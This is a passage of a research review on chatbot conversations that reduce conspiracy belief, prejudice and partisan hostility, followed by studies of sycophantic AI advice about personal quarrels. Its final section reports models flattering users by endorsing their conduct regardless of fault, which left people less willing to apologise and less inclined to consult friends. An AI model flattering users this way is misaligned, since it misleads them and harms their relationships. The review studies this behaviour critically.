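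The follow-ups tested whether people became more sceptical of the next conspiracy theory. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. Among the 270 believers who came back, those who had had the dialogue had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about this second incident. The researchers had not preregistered this study. In the preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment, 872 people answered questions about a shooting at a church in Michigan. The dialogue had no detectable effect on their beliefs about the shooting (a difference of 0.5 points). People who had had the dialogue scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted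 for who had returned.

The Kirk experiment also included four questions about political violence, such as whether one's own side would be justified in using it after losing an election. Average support was about 12 out of 100 after both the dialogue and the pet debate. Support had little room to fall, so this is weak evidence that the dialogue can't reduce it. But the result shows that belief in a plot can drop without any visible change in attitudes to harming opponents.

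### From false beliefs to warmth towards Jews

Most conspiracy theories have little to do with how believers treat the people around them. The most common subject in the 2024 study was the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Someone who stops blaming the CIA for it may be better informed, but probably won't treat other people differently. Changing a believer's mind matters more for behaviour when the theory accuses people whom the believer might meet, work with or threaten.

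In January 2025, for *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who rated at least one of six claims above 50. The claims included that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events and that historians exaggerate the Holocaust. About half of those who completed the initial survey met this threshold. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study, according to its page about the research. ADL has an obvious interest in a positive result, but the researchers had preregistered their main predictions.

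The believers gave very different reasons. In the 112 discussions of the conspiracy theory that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the make-up of the American population, 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one participant, so it would be hard to write a leaflet that answered them all.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued with one group about their conspiracy beliefs and talked with a second about working from home. A third group had the same conversation as the second, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous. The third condition revealed the study's purpose without offering evidence, so it helps show how much people will change their answers just to look better.

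The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the chat about working from home and by 9.3 points more than the chat with the warning. The effect was about as large as for the older theories in the 2024 study, but smaller among people who believed the most antisemitic theories or disliked Jews the most.

As a measure of outgroup warmth, participants also rated how favourably they saw Jews, from 0 to 100. Across the whole sample, the dialogue made no significant difference (0.95 points more than the unrelated chat, 95% interval −0.6 to 2.5). But among the 266 participants who had started below 50, favourability rose by 7.3 points more after the dialogue than after the unrelated chat (*d* = 0.45, interval 3.5 to 11.2), and by 6.1 points more than after the warning (*d* = 0.37).

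The researchers describe the 7.3 points as a 25% increase, which implies that these people started at about 29 and ended at around 37, still well on the unfavourable side. The people who already liked Jews barely changed on average. That makes sense, because a person can like their Jewish colleagues and still believe a conspiracy theory about the Rothschilds.

Rabb and colleagues conclude that conspiracy beliefs help cause prejudice, since correcting the beliefs reduced it. This is plausible, but the experiment assigned people to conversations, not to beliefs. Some may have warmed to Jews because Claude told them something sympathetic about Jewish history, even if they still believed the theory. Researchers could test this by having the AI discuss Jewish history without addressing the theory.

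### Five weeks later

Of the 1,224 participants, 896 answered a second survey 35 to 44 days later. In the group that had the debunking dialogue, average belief had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 during the experiment and was 70.3 at the second survey, so 80% of the original drop remained. Belief in the comparison group had also fallen in the meantime, so the difference between the groups shrank by more than the 2.9 points that belief rose in the dialogue group.

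The researchers report that 49% of the effect on belief remained, and 53% of the effect on favourability among people who began unfavourable. These figures are based on how well each person's immediate change predicted their change at the follow-up, so they are not the share retained as defined earlier. A participant might have warmed to Jews during the experiment because a friend had just introduced her to a Jewish neighbour. If her change lasted, it would help to produce a high figure, whatever the AI did. Costello, Rabb and colleagues used the same method in the Kirk follow-up and called the results only suggestive for this reason.

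However, when the randomly assigned groups are compared directly, the dialogue had no significant effect after five weeks on favourability towards Jews among people who began with an unfavourable view, although its effect on belief was still significant. With at most 266 people, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect. The dialogue seems to have made people with a low opinion of Jews somewhat warmer towards them on the day, but nobody yet knows whether they stayed warmer.

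### What believers do

None of these experiments observed how participants treated the people a conspiracy theory accuses. A man who rates Jews at 37 instead of 29 might stop posting insults about them or might post just as many. He might also have no dealings with Jews before or after the experiment.

Researchers could let participants choose between a short conversation with a Jewish stranger and a dull task, adapting the choice that Lira Luttges and colleagues gave to supporters of rival parties. They could also let participants share a bonus payment with that stranger.

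Such a test would need many people, because those with the most room to improve are a minority even among believers. Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2 on behaviour takes about 393 people in each of two groups. In the experiment by Rabb and colleagues, about half of the people surveyed were believers, and 22% of those believers began with an unfavourable view of Jews. At those rates, researchers would have to survey roughly 7,200 people to find enough participants, and more if they wanted to follow them up a month later.

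## Reducing hostility towards another group

Evidence can weaken a false belief about a group, but people often dislike a group without believing any conspiracy theory about it. A Democrat, for example, may find Republicans callous. Meeting members of the disliked group is one long-established way to reduce hostility, and researchers are now testing whether a conversation with an AI can have some of the same effect.

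Researchers have tried three main procedures. A chatbot can play a typical member of the other group, play someone whose opinions don't fit their party, or speak as itself and try to change the participant's attitude. In the third procedure, it encourages the participant to see things from the group's point of view or appeals to the participant's own moral values.

### Why contact helps, and why people avoid it

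The psychologist Gordon Allport developed intergroup contact theory, the idea behind this remedy, in the 1950s. According to Lira Luttges and colleagues, a well-known analysis of more than 500 results attributed the benefits of contact to people learning about the other group, becoming less anxious about dealing with it and empathising with it more. Lower anxiety and greater empathy mattered more than knowledge. Some researchers think the evidence for the theory is weaker than its reputation suggests.

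Whether a conversation reduces hostility also depends on its topic. In an experiment by Santoro and Broockman, supporters of rival American parties became less hostile after describing their perfect day to each other, but not after discussing their disagreements. The benefit had faded three months later.

The larger obstacle is that people avoid such meetings. Phone location data show that Thanksgiving dinners end earlier when the guests come from areas with different politics. In experiments, both liberals and conservatives give up money to avoid hearing the other side's opinions, and they expect hearing them to be more unpleasant than it is.

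Lira Luttges and colleagues measured this reluctance in 608 partisans. Participants repeatedly chose between a three-minute text conversation about immigration with an opponent and writing about their own death. The researchers adjusted the length of the writing task until the two options seemed equally bad, and participants had to carry out their final choice. On average, three minutes with a human opponent seemed as bad as 9.65 minutes of writing about their own death, compared with 5.06 minutes for an AI opponent.

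These averages suggest that an AI halves the aversion, but a minority of participants with very strong feelings raised them. The medians were 3.38 minutes for a human and 3.00 for an AI, so the typical participant minded a human only slightly more than an AI. An AI mainly removes an obstacle for people who strongly want to avoid an opponent.

### A chatbot that plays the other side

Lira Luttges and colleagues call a conversation with a chatbot that represents the other group "synthetic contact". They tested it in four further studies, bringing the total to 3,960 partisans. In the first two of these four, the system prompt only told GPT-4o to answer as an American consumer who identified as a Democrat or a Republican. Participants had to find out what the other side thought about environmental policy.

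In one study, 500 Democrats and Republicans answered six questions about their own green habits on a scale from 1 to 5, and guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats guessed an average of 2.2 for Republicans, whose own answers averaged 3.7. Republicans were much closer, guessing 4.0 for Democrats, whose own answers averaged 4.1. The questions asked about personal habits, such as avoiding waste, and some of the Democrats' error may have arisen because they were thinking of how Republicans vote.

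After ten minutes with the chatbot, the average Democrat's error fell from 1.7 points to 1.1, and the average Republican's from 0.7 to 0.5. The chatbot was inaccurate. Its answers as a Republican averaged 3.1, well below real Republicans' answers but closer to them than most Democrats' guesses were. Warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points out of 100 (*d* = 0.37). About half the participants became warmer, and most of the rest didn't change. The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise may have come from asking people the same question twice.

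The study that compared a political chat with a pet debate and Space Invaders included 679 Democrats. Those who had talked to the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2 on average, about 12 points higher than either comparison group did (*d* = 0.58 and 0.59).

The researchers think synthetic contact works mostly by giving people information that contradicts their stereotypes, whereas human contact works mostly through feelings. They had a language model score all the conversations, and the political chatbots differed most from the pet chatbot in how far they contradicted stereotypes. But the researchers had told the model to give the lowest score to any conversation in which the chatbot represented no social group, so the pet chatbot was almost bound to score low. The participants' own changes are more informative. Democrats whose guesses improved more also warmed more, though the correlation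 was a modest 0.22. Among Republicans the correlation was about zero, yet they became warmer too, so corrected beliefs can't be the whole explanation.

### Choosing to meet a real opponent

Lira Luttges and colleagues then tested whether synthetic contact makes people more willing to meet members of the other party. They had 1,069 Democrats and Republicans spend five minutes either asking a chatbot what the other party thinks about immigration or debating cats and dogs. Each participant then chose between three minutes with a real opponent and three minutes of writing about death.

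Among those who had talked to the political chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the others. The odds ratio was 1.33, with an interval from 1.04 to 1.71, so the true effect could be very small. This corresponds to a *d* of about 0.16, roughly a third of the immediate effect on warmth in the researchers' other five-minute experiment. The effect was significant among Republicans but not among Democrats, although the difference between the parties could easily be due to chance.

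This is the best evidence so far that a conversation with an AI can affect how opponents deal with each other, but the two chatbots differed in tone as well as subject. For this experiment, the researchers had rewritten the political chatbot's instructions to make it warm and funny, tell stories, acknowledge reasonable points and admit where its own side was wrong. The pet chatbot still had instructions to debate and look for points to argue about. People may be more willing to talk to a stranger after a friendly chat than after an argument.

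Friendliness is less likely to explain the 12-point difference in warmth, because in that study, which used the older instructions, the scoring model rated the pet chatbot about as friendly as the Republican one and slightly more empathic. But the researchers didn't offer those participants the choice of a real conversation.

### The warmth a week later

The last study was the one-week follow-up described earlier, in which 1,104 Democrats had a five-minute chat and 924 returned. In the planned analysis, 11% of the effect remained after a week (0.05 ÷ 0.46). In thermometer points, the effect fell from 9.75 to 1.03. The interval for the later effect runs from −0.41 to 2.47, and even the upper end is only about a quarter of the original effect.

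The combined estimate of 0.12 (interval 0.02 to 0.23), which includes a follow-up of the ten-minute experiment, suggests that about a quarter of the effect remained. But it doesn't adjust for how warm people were at the start, because the ten-minute experiment didn't measure this. In the five-minute study, the political chatbot group seems to have started slightly warmer by chance, which would inflate the unadjusted figure. More of the effect seemed to remain among the more extreme half of partisans (*d* = 0.26), but this finding was exploratory, and the planned test for such a difference was not significant.

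### Opponents who agree and allies who don't

People usually expect a political opponent to disagree with them, so a conversation that confirms this may teach them little. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations reduce polarization more when the other speaker's opinions differ from those expected of their party. An AI is useful for this because researchers can give it any combination of party and opinion.

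In September 2025, 1,983 American partisans each described their position on an issue they cared about, then exchanged up to four messages with GPT-4.1. In a 2×2 design, the researchers varied whether the chatbot played a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and whether it agreed or disagreed with the participant. A Democrat who opposes tariffs, for example, might talk to a Republican who also opposes them. The researchers compared the other conditions with the one where the chatbot shared the participant's party and agreed with them, since most political talk is of that kind.

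The main outcome was affective polarisation, which is warmth towards one's own party minus warmth towards the other. It was 5.3 points lower among people who had talked to an opponent who agreed with them than in the comparison condition. Their warmth towards the other party was 4.3 points higher, and their warmth towards their own was one point lower.

Talking with a disagreeing member of one's own party also lowered affective polarisation by 3.1 points, but 2.3 of those points came from cooler feelings towards one's own party. Joan would count as less polarised because she liked Democrats less, while her opinion of Republicans had hardly changed. That may make her less tribal, but her Republican neighbour would have no reason to expect better treatment from her. The comparison group had also just had a pleasant chat with an ally, so some of the apparent cooling could be due to that group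 becoming fonder of their own party.

A chatbot opponent that disagreed with participants raised their warmth towards the other party by 2.3 points, but this effect disappeared among those who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants answered what looked like an unrelated survey. The effect of the agreeable opponent on warmth towards the other party had fallen from 4.27 points to 0.48, so again 11% of it remained. The estimate is imprecise enough that as much as half the effect could have remained. The only difference that was still clearly significant was that people who had talked to a dissenting ally thought their own party's views were further from theirs.

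Participants were less satisfied with all three of these conversations than with the agreeable ally, and least satisfied with the dissenting one. Lower satisfaction would matter for a product that people can close whenever they like. People who had talked to an opponent were also less willing to discuss politics again with the group the chatbot represented. But they were asked about the other party while the comparison group was asked about its own, so the result may only show that people prefer to talk to their own side.

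### Stories and moral values

In deep canvassing, a trained canvasser has a long, non-judgemental conversation with a voter, originally on a doorstep. They exchange experiences, and the canvasser encourages the voter to take another person's perspective. In an early experiment, deep canvassing reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Campaigns use it sparingly because canvassers need training and time.

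In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues used a language model as the canvasser. They randomly assigned 1,108 Americans to discuss either immigration or smartphones with it, in conversations with the same structure. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice (*d* = 0.12) and increased support for pro-immigration policies (*d* = 0.14). Both effects are small, but prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign. If the standard deviation was 20 to 30 points, as it often is on such scales, the later effect was a *d* of about 0.09 to 0.13, so most of the original effect probably lasted.

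Attitudes changed most in conversations where the AI asked about the person's experience of immigration, the person acknowledged having none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only provided information did not predict change. Researchers found the opposite for conspiracy theories, where stories worked less well than facts. However, this result is only a correlation, and people who readily admit to having no experience of a subject may be easier to persuade anyway.

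Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, combined deep canvassing with moral matching, which means framing an argument in terms of values the listener already holds. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. GPT-4o, instructed to appeal to each person's main concerns, then argued for transgender rights over about six exchanges. For example, it could mention medical associations' guidelines to someone who cared about authority. The control group had no conversation.

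The researchers randomised 2,877 Americans. Those who had the conversation felt about 4 points warmer towards transgender people immediately afterwards and were more supportive of their rights (0.09 standard deviations). The largest effect was on willingness to sign a petition, share information or raise the subject with friends (0.23). But the chatbot was instructed to suggest action at the end, so people reported these intentions just after it had encouraged them to get involved. By the second survey a week later, the effect on these intentions had fallen to 0.04.

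Drop-out makes even the immediate results less certain. During the first survey, 12.2% of the conversation group dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about who left, only the effect on intentions is certain to be positive.

The moral matching was also less personal than the design suggests. In about nine out of ten conversations, the chatbot emphasised fairness most, whatever the participant cared about. It used both of the person's top two concerns in 36% of conversations and neither in 16%. People whose conversations matched their values better warmed more to the other group at first, but not a week later. Since the chatbot tried to match values in every conversation, the experiment can't show whether matching works better than a good general argument.

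### Arguing people towards the middle

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, aimed at people's positions on policy more than their feelings. Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, had 811 Americans rate on a seven-point scale how much their country should support Ukraine. Those who chose the midpoint, keeping support as it was, could not take part. For six minutes, GPT-4o either argued for the midpoint or encouraged people in the view they already held. (Whether an operator should get to choose the position people are moved towards is a separate question.)

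After the first conversation, 32.8% of participants had moved closer to the middle, compared with 9.1% after the second. The second chatbot, which Walter calls neutral, had instructions to strengthen people's confidence in their opinions, so it may have kept some of them from moderating. It doesn't seem to have made many people more extreme, since only 6.7% of that group moved away from the middle.

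A month later, 70.1% of participants answered a disguised follow-up survey from a different researcher account, and the effect on their positions was still significant. The conversation hadn't improved their feelings towards people who disagreed with them, even on the day, although they did say they could understand opposing views better.

In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared the AI with human persuaders and with a page of text containing the same arguments. The human persuaders held the opposite view to the person they were talking to and could earn a dollar by moving that person towards the middle. Views shifted by roughly 10% after all three methods, with no significant differences between them. The experiment had no untreated group, so some of the shift might have happened anyway. The effect lasted in the Ukraine experiment, but Walter describes no later follow-up in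 this one, so the two experiments don't show whether persuasion by an AI outlasts persuasion by a person.

People enjoyed the AI conversation most. It was also the only conversation after which they saw opponents' moral values as more similar to their own, by 2.9 points out of 100. After the human conversations, both persuaders and listeners said they understood the other side less well than before. This fits Santoro and Broockman's finding that real opponents gain little from discussing their disagreements. When participants could share a dollar with someone who held the opposite view, all three groups gave 20 to 25 cents on average.

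The way an AI argues also affects how people feel about opponents. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel had GPT-4o-mini argue against participants' most extreme position on issues such as gun regulation. Across two experiments with 1,035 Americans, one version of the AI argued bluntly, while another made the same kind of case but acknowledged the participant's points, hedged its own and ended each message with a question. A control group talked about firefighters.

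The blunt and receptive chatbots made people's opinions less extreme by about the same amount (*d* = 0.28 and 0.27). But people who had talked to the receptive chatbot felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them than the firefighter group did (*d* = 0.23), and much warmer than people who had talked to the blunt one (*d* = 0.55). On this measure, the blunt chatbot seems to have made people more hostile towards those who disagreed with them, even though it moderated their views. On a second measure, of traits such as selfishness and open-mindedness, the receptive chatbot had the same benefit and the blunt one did no harm.

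The receptive chatbot also left people more willing to talk to someone who disagreed with them than the blunt one did (*d* = 0.29). Hruschka and Appel tested this only against the blunt chatbot, so the difference may be due to the blunt chatbot putting people off. Participants copied the receptive style while chatting with the AI, but when they then replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic, they were no more receptive than anyone else. The researchers measured everything in the same session.

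### Why some effects last longer than others

The table compares the experiments that had a follow-up.

| Study | Outcome | At once | Later | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards Republicans | 9.75 points | 1.03 after a week | 11% |
| Kim and colleagues, agreeable opponent | Warmth towards the other party | 4.27 points | 0.48 after a month | 11% |
| Kim and colleagues, agreeable opponent | Perceived distance from the other party's views | −11.3 points | −4.6 after a month | 40% |
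| Crabtree and colleagues | Warmth towards transgender people | 3.9 points | 1.7 after a week | 43% |
| Crabtree and colleagues | Support for transgender rights | 0.09 SD | 0.09 SD after a week | 99% |
| Costello and colleagues | Prejudice against undocumented immigrants | *d* = 0.12 | 2.56 points after five weeks | Probably most of it |
| Walter | Position on Ukraine | 0.39 points out of 7 | Still significant after a month | Not reported |

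Changes in opinions and beliefs may last longer than changes in warmth. The best evidence comes from measuring both in the same people after the same conversation. In the experiment by Crabtree and colleagues, the effect on support for rights faded less than the effect on warmth. In the one by Kim and colleagues, the effect on people's picture of what opponents think faded less than the effect on their feelings about them. In the experiment on antisemitic theories, the effect on belief was clearer after five weeks than the effect on favourability. But each of these comparisons is imprecise. For example, the later effect on support for transgender rights could be anything from zero to twice the original. The deep-canvassing result also shows that a reduction in prejudice can last, at least when the conversation is built around stories.

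The length of the conversation explains very little about how long the effect lasts. Walter's six-minute chats still had an effect a month later, while the five-minute chats with a simulated Republican had lost most of theirs within a week. Lira Luttges and colleagues also followed up their ten-minute conversations, which retained about the same unadjusted share of their effect as the five-minute ones (26% and 24%).

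How long the effect lasts could depend on the topic if everyday news undoes it. Americans often hear about the failings of the rival party, and the two studies in which only 11% of the effect remained both measured warmth towards a party. But immigration was just as prominent during the 2024 campaign, and the effect found by Costello and colleagues lasted through it. It may be easier to stay sympathetic towards immigrants after hearing one person's story than towards a party whose leaders are often on television. No experiment has used the same procedure on both a party and another kind of group, so this is a guess.

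How hostile people are at the start doesn't explain much about why effects fade either. Very hostile people have the most room to improve and perhaps the furthest to fall back, and the Democrats in the one-week study began low, at about 20 out of 100. But the most extreme partisans seem to have kept more of the effect, not less. Crabtree and colleagues found the reverse, with less lasting warmth among conservatives.

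The size of the first effect may explain more of the pattern than any of these. At follow-up, most of the remaining effects on feelings were about 0.1 standard deviations or smaller, whether the original effect was 0.12 or 0.46. Participants who guess the study's aim may inflate a large immediate effect, and they would have little reason to give the same answer a week later. A low share retained would then partly mean that the first measurement was too high.

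A short-lived effect could still be useful if it lasted until the person met someone from the other side. The participants who chose a real conversation had it straight away, when their warmth was presumably highest. But the chatbot persuaded only six extra people in every hundred to choose one, so researchers can't easily tell whether the conversation had lasting benefits. Even if it permanently raised those six people's warmth by half a standard deviation, the group's average would rise by only 0.03 standard deviations, and detecting that would take more than 17,000 people per group. A far easier test would be to give everyone the real conversation, have a random half talk to a simulated opponent first, and ask both people in each pair a month later what they think of the other side.

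## Advising a person about a quarrel or a personal problem

Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel usually wants help rather than a debate, and the chatbot has only their account of what happened. It can therefore easily end up taking their side. To study the effects, researchers have compared versions of the same model that agree with users, stay neutral or challenge them.

Suppose Ruth writes, "I didn't invite Dana because she complains about everything, and now she's furious. Did I do anything wrong?" Three kinds of answer might look like this:

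| Answer | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | "No. It was your weekend, and you had every right to keep it relaxed. You aren't responsible for her reaction." |
| Neutral | "You wanted a relaxed weekend, and Dana learned from photographs that you'd left her out. Some people would feel they owed a friend an explanation beforehand, and others wouldn't." |
| Challenging | "You're assuming she would have complained. Even if you're right, you let her find out from photographs. What stopped you from telling her?" |

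The sycophantic answer might be correct. If Dana had spent the last two trips shouting at everyone, a sensible friend could give the same answer. But a sycophantic model would have agreed with Ruth either way, so nobody can identify sycophancy from a single reply. To detect it, researchers need either an independent judgement of who was in the wrong or a test of whether the model's verdict depends on who is asking.

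### How often models take the user's side

To compare models with human judgement, Cheng and colleagues gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Another language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Prompts | Human endorsement | Models' endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | 48% more than humans |
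| 2,000 Reddit posts about quarrels | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts | Not given | 47% |

The Reddit posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Human endorsement was zero because the researchers chose only posts where voters had blamed the writer.

The headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it seems to be a gap in percentage points and probably doesn't mean that models affirmed users about one and a half times as often. The rates also leave out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action clearly. For the general requests, the median model gave a clear verdict only 885 times.

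Reddit voters can also be wrong. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged posts from the same forum. When the writer was at fault according to both the top Reddit comment and a language model, participants still disagreed with that verdict 27% of the time.

Isley and colleagues therefore measured sycophancy without relying on the voters. They gave each quarrel to a model twice, once in the writer's own words and once in a neutral third-person version, and checked which version made the model blame the writer more. A score of 0.5 means neither version tends to draw more blame, and a higher score means the model blames the writer less when the writer is the one asking. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while Llama 4 Scout, a model anyone can download, scored 0.56.

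The three commercial models are newer than those Cheng and colleagues tested, and they don't seem to favour a person merely because that person is the one asking. But a neutral retelling of Ruth's message would still leave out whatever she left out, so this test can't detect errors that come from having only one side's account.

The test also didn't include users who push back. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where it gave personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Across all topics, the rate was 18% when people pushed back and 9% when they didn't, and people pushed back most often about relationships. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in a test that continued conversations where earlier models had already given in.

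Tact can also score as sycophancy on some measures. Isley and colleagues rewrote Reddit comments so that they acknowledged the poster's point of view but still blamed the poster. The tactful versions scored as more sycophantic on common measures, which count signs such as validation and positive wording. This criticism applies less to Cheng and colleagues, who judged whether a reply endorsed the person's action.

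### One conversation with an AI that agrees

Cheng and colleagues then tested how sycophancy affects people, in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from Reddit, as the person voters had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed their conduct or agreed with the voters. The second kind was critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. In the third, participants chatted for eight turns with a sycophantic or a critical version of GPT-4o about a real quarrel from their past.

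The table gives the difference between the sycophantic and critical conditions, in points on seven-point scales.

| Participants | What they did | What else varied | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Read a reply to an imagined dilemma | Warm, human-like or neutral, machine-like tone | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| 801 | Read a reply to an imagined dilemma | Whether the reply was labelled as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
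| 800 | Discussed their own quarrel | Nothing | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had opinions about them, whereas someone imagining a dilemma has little to go on except a paragraph describing it and the AI's reply. In the live chats, *d* was roughly −0.26 for willingness to repair, as calculated earlier, and about 0.6 for feeling in the right, calculated the same way. The conversation therefore affected people's judgement of themselves more than what they intended to do about the quarrel.

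The exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person is consistent with this. After critical replies, 75% of the letters contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones.

Being less willing to apologise isn't always bad. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, and some participants had presumably been treated badly and owed no apology. In the imagined dilemmas, participants played a person whom voters had blamed, so it is clearer that an apology was owed.

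Sycophantic replies influenced participants about as much in a machine-like tone as in a warm one. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it affected their judgement of the quarrel about as much as one they thought a human had written. Experiments of this size can miss modest differences, so labelling replies as AI-written might still have reduced their influence a little.

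*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested labels more directly, in a larger experiment where 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic GPT-4o. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. The two warnings about agreement lowered people's trust in the chatbot's integrity (*d* = −0.18 and −0.16), but no label significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair things. The two warnings could still have reduced how right people felt by up to about 0.2 standard deviations, which would be much smaller than the difference between a sycophantic and a critical adviser.

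### Three weeks of personal advice

People who confide in a chatbot often do so repeatedly, and they usually have friends who might correct a mistaken impression. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies, with 3,075 people, on how sycophantic AI affects those friendships.

The first three studies were short. In one, 228 people said that when discussing a personal problem, they wanted care and recognition much more from people close to them than from an AI. In the next, 391 people discussed a problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic one felt it gave them more care (*d* = 0.54) and more recognition (*d* = 0.73), but no more useful information.

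In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, then discussed their problem with one of the two AIs. Those who used the sycophantic AI expected to work harder to make that person understand them (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (*d* = 0.26). If Ruth feels that way after telling a chatbot about the weekend, she may not ask the mutual friend who could tell her why Dana was hurt.

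In the fourth study, which lasted three weeks, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about problems they picked from a list of 16. The list focused on questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement is most likely to do harm there. All three AIs used GPT-4o and kept no memory of earlier conversations. GPT-4o tends to agree with people without being told to, so the researchers made the neutral AI by adding a second step that removed affirming language from GPT-4o's ordinary replies.

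| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family over the AI | 0.37 points weaker out of 7 (*d* = 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (*d* = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference (*d* = −0.03) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference (*d* = −0.08) |
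| Openness to being wrong | No detectable difference (*d* = 0.01) |

By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Preference for people over the AI was the only one of the study's four main outcomes on which the sycophantic and neutral groups differed. The result for satisfaction with social life needs repeating because that measure was exploratory, though preregistered.

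The lower satisfaction comes from comparing two groups that both used AI. The group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, and the satisfaction question was in the weekly ones. So the sycophantic AI may have made people less satisfied with their friends, or the neutral AI may have made them more satisfied. The researchers also did not report whether the difference lasted after the conversations stopped.

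One plausible reason is how well people felt the AI understood them. People with the neutral AI felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but with the sycophantic AI that gap was only 0.13 points. People with a smaller gap were less satisfied with their social lives, though this link is only a correlation.

Some of the shift away from human advisers may not depend on sycophancy. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. People became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice if their AI had no personal information about them or remembered only earlier conversations. If the AI had a profile based on a survey, they didn't become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Every group used an AI, so thinking about relationship problems for five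 days without one might have had a similar effect.

### Do the two teams' results conflict?

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate preregistered experiment with 1,099 people to test whether people had become less satisfied with their friends because the sycophantic AI had led them to blame those friends. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more, and took that person's perspective no less, than people who had talked to the neutral one.

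Cheng and colleagues also studied single conversations and found clear harm. Their experiment differed from this one in nearly everything except the subject, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Ibrahim and colleagues, single conversation |
|---|---|---|
| What the sycophantic AI did | Treated the user's actions as justified | Agreed with the user's views |
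| What the other AI did | Disapproved of the user's actions | Presented several points of view without taking sides |
| What the researchers measured | Feeling in the right and willingness to repair things | Blaming the other person and taking their perspective |

The measures alone could explain the different results. Ruth might decide that the quarrel was a misunderstanding, so neither she nor Dana did anything wrong. She would then see no need to apologise, although she blamed Dana no more than before.

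The comparison conditions matter as much. Suppose willingness to repair averages 4.9 after a critical AI, 4.6 after a neutral one and 4.4 after a sycophantic one. A study comparing sycophantic with critical AI would find a difference of 0.5 points, while one comparing sycophantic with neutral AI would find 0.2. The extra 0.3 points in the first study would come from criticism making people more willing to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues also report that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval, which would bring the effect of a neutral AI even closer to that of a sycophantic one.

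A smaller difference is also easier to miss. If half of the live-chat effect on repair came from criticism, the other half would be a *d* of about 0.13. An experiment with 1,099 people in two equal groups would give a significant result for an effect of that size only about 58% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and suggested that this might be why people became less willing to make amends. If so, a neutral AI that presents several points of view should have left people better at taking the other person's perspective than a sycophantic one did. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such difference, which weakens this explanation but is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results.

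### Why people choose the AI that agrees with them

In the live chats about real quarrels, people rated the sycophantic AI's replies 0.46 points higher for quality than the critical AI's, and were 0.61 points more willing to use the sycophantic AI again. Many called it "objective" or "fair" even though it only repeated their own view. People who want an outside opinion may therefore mistakenly believe they got one.

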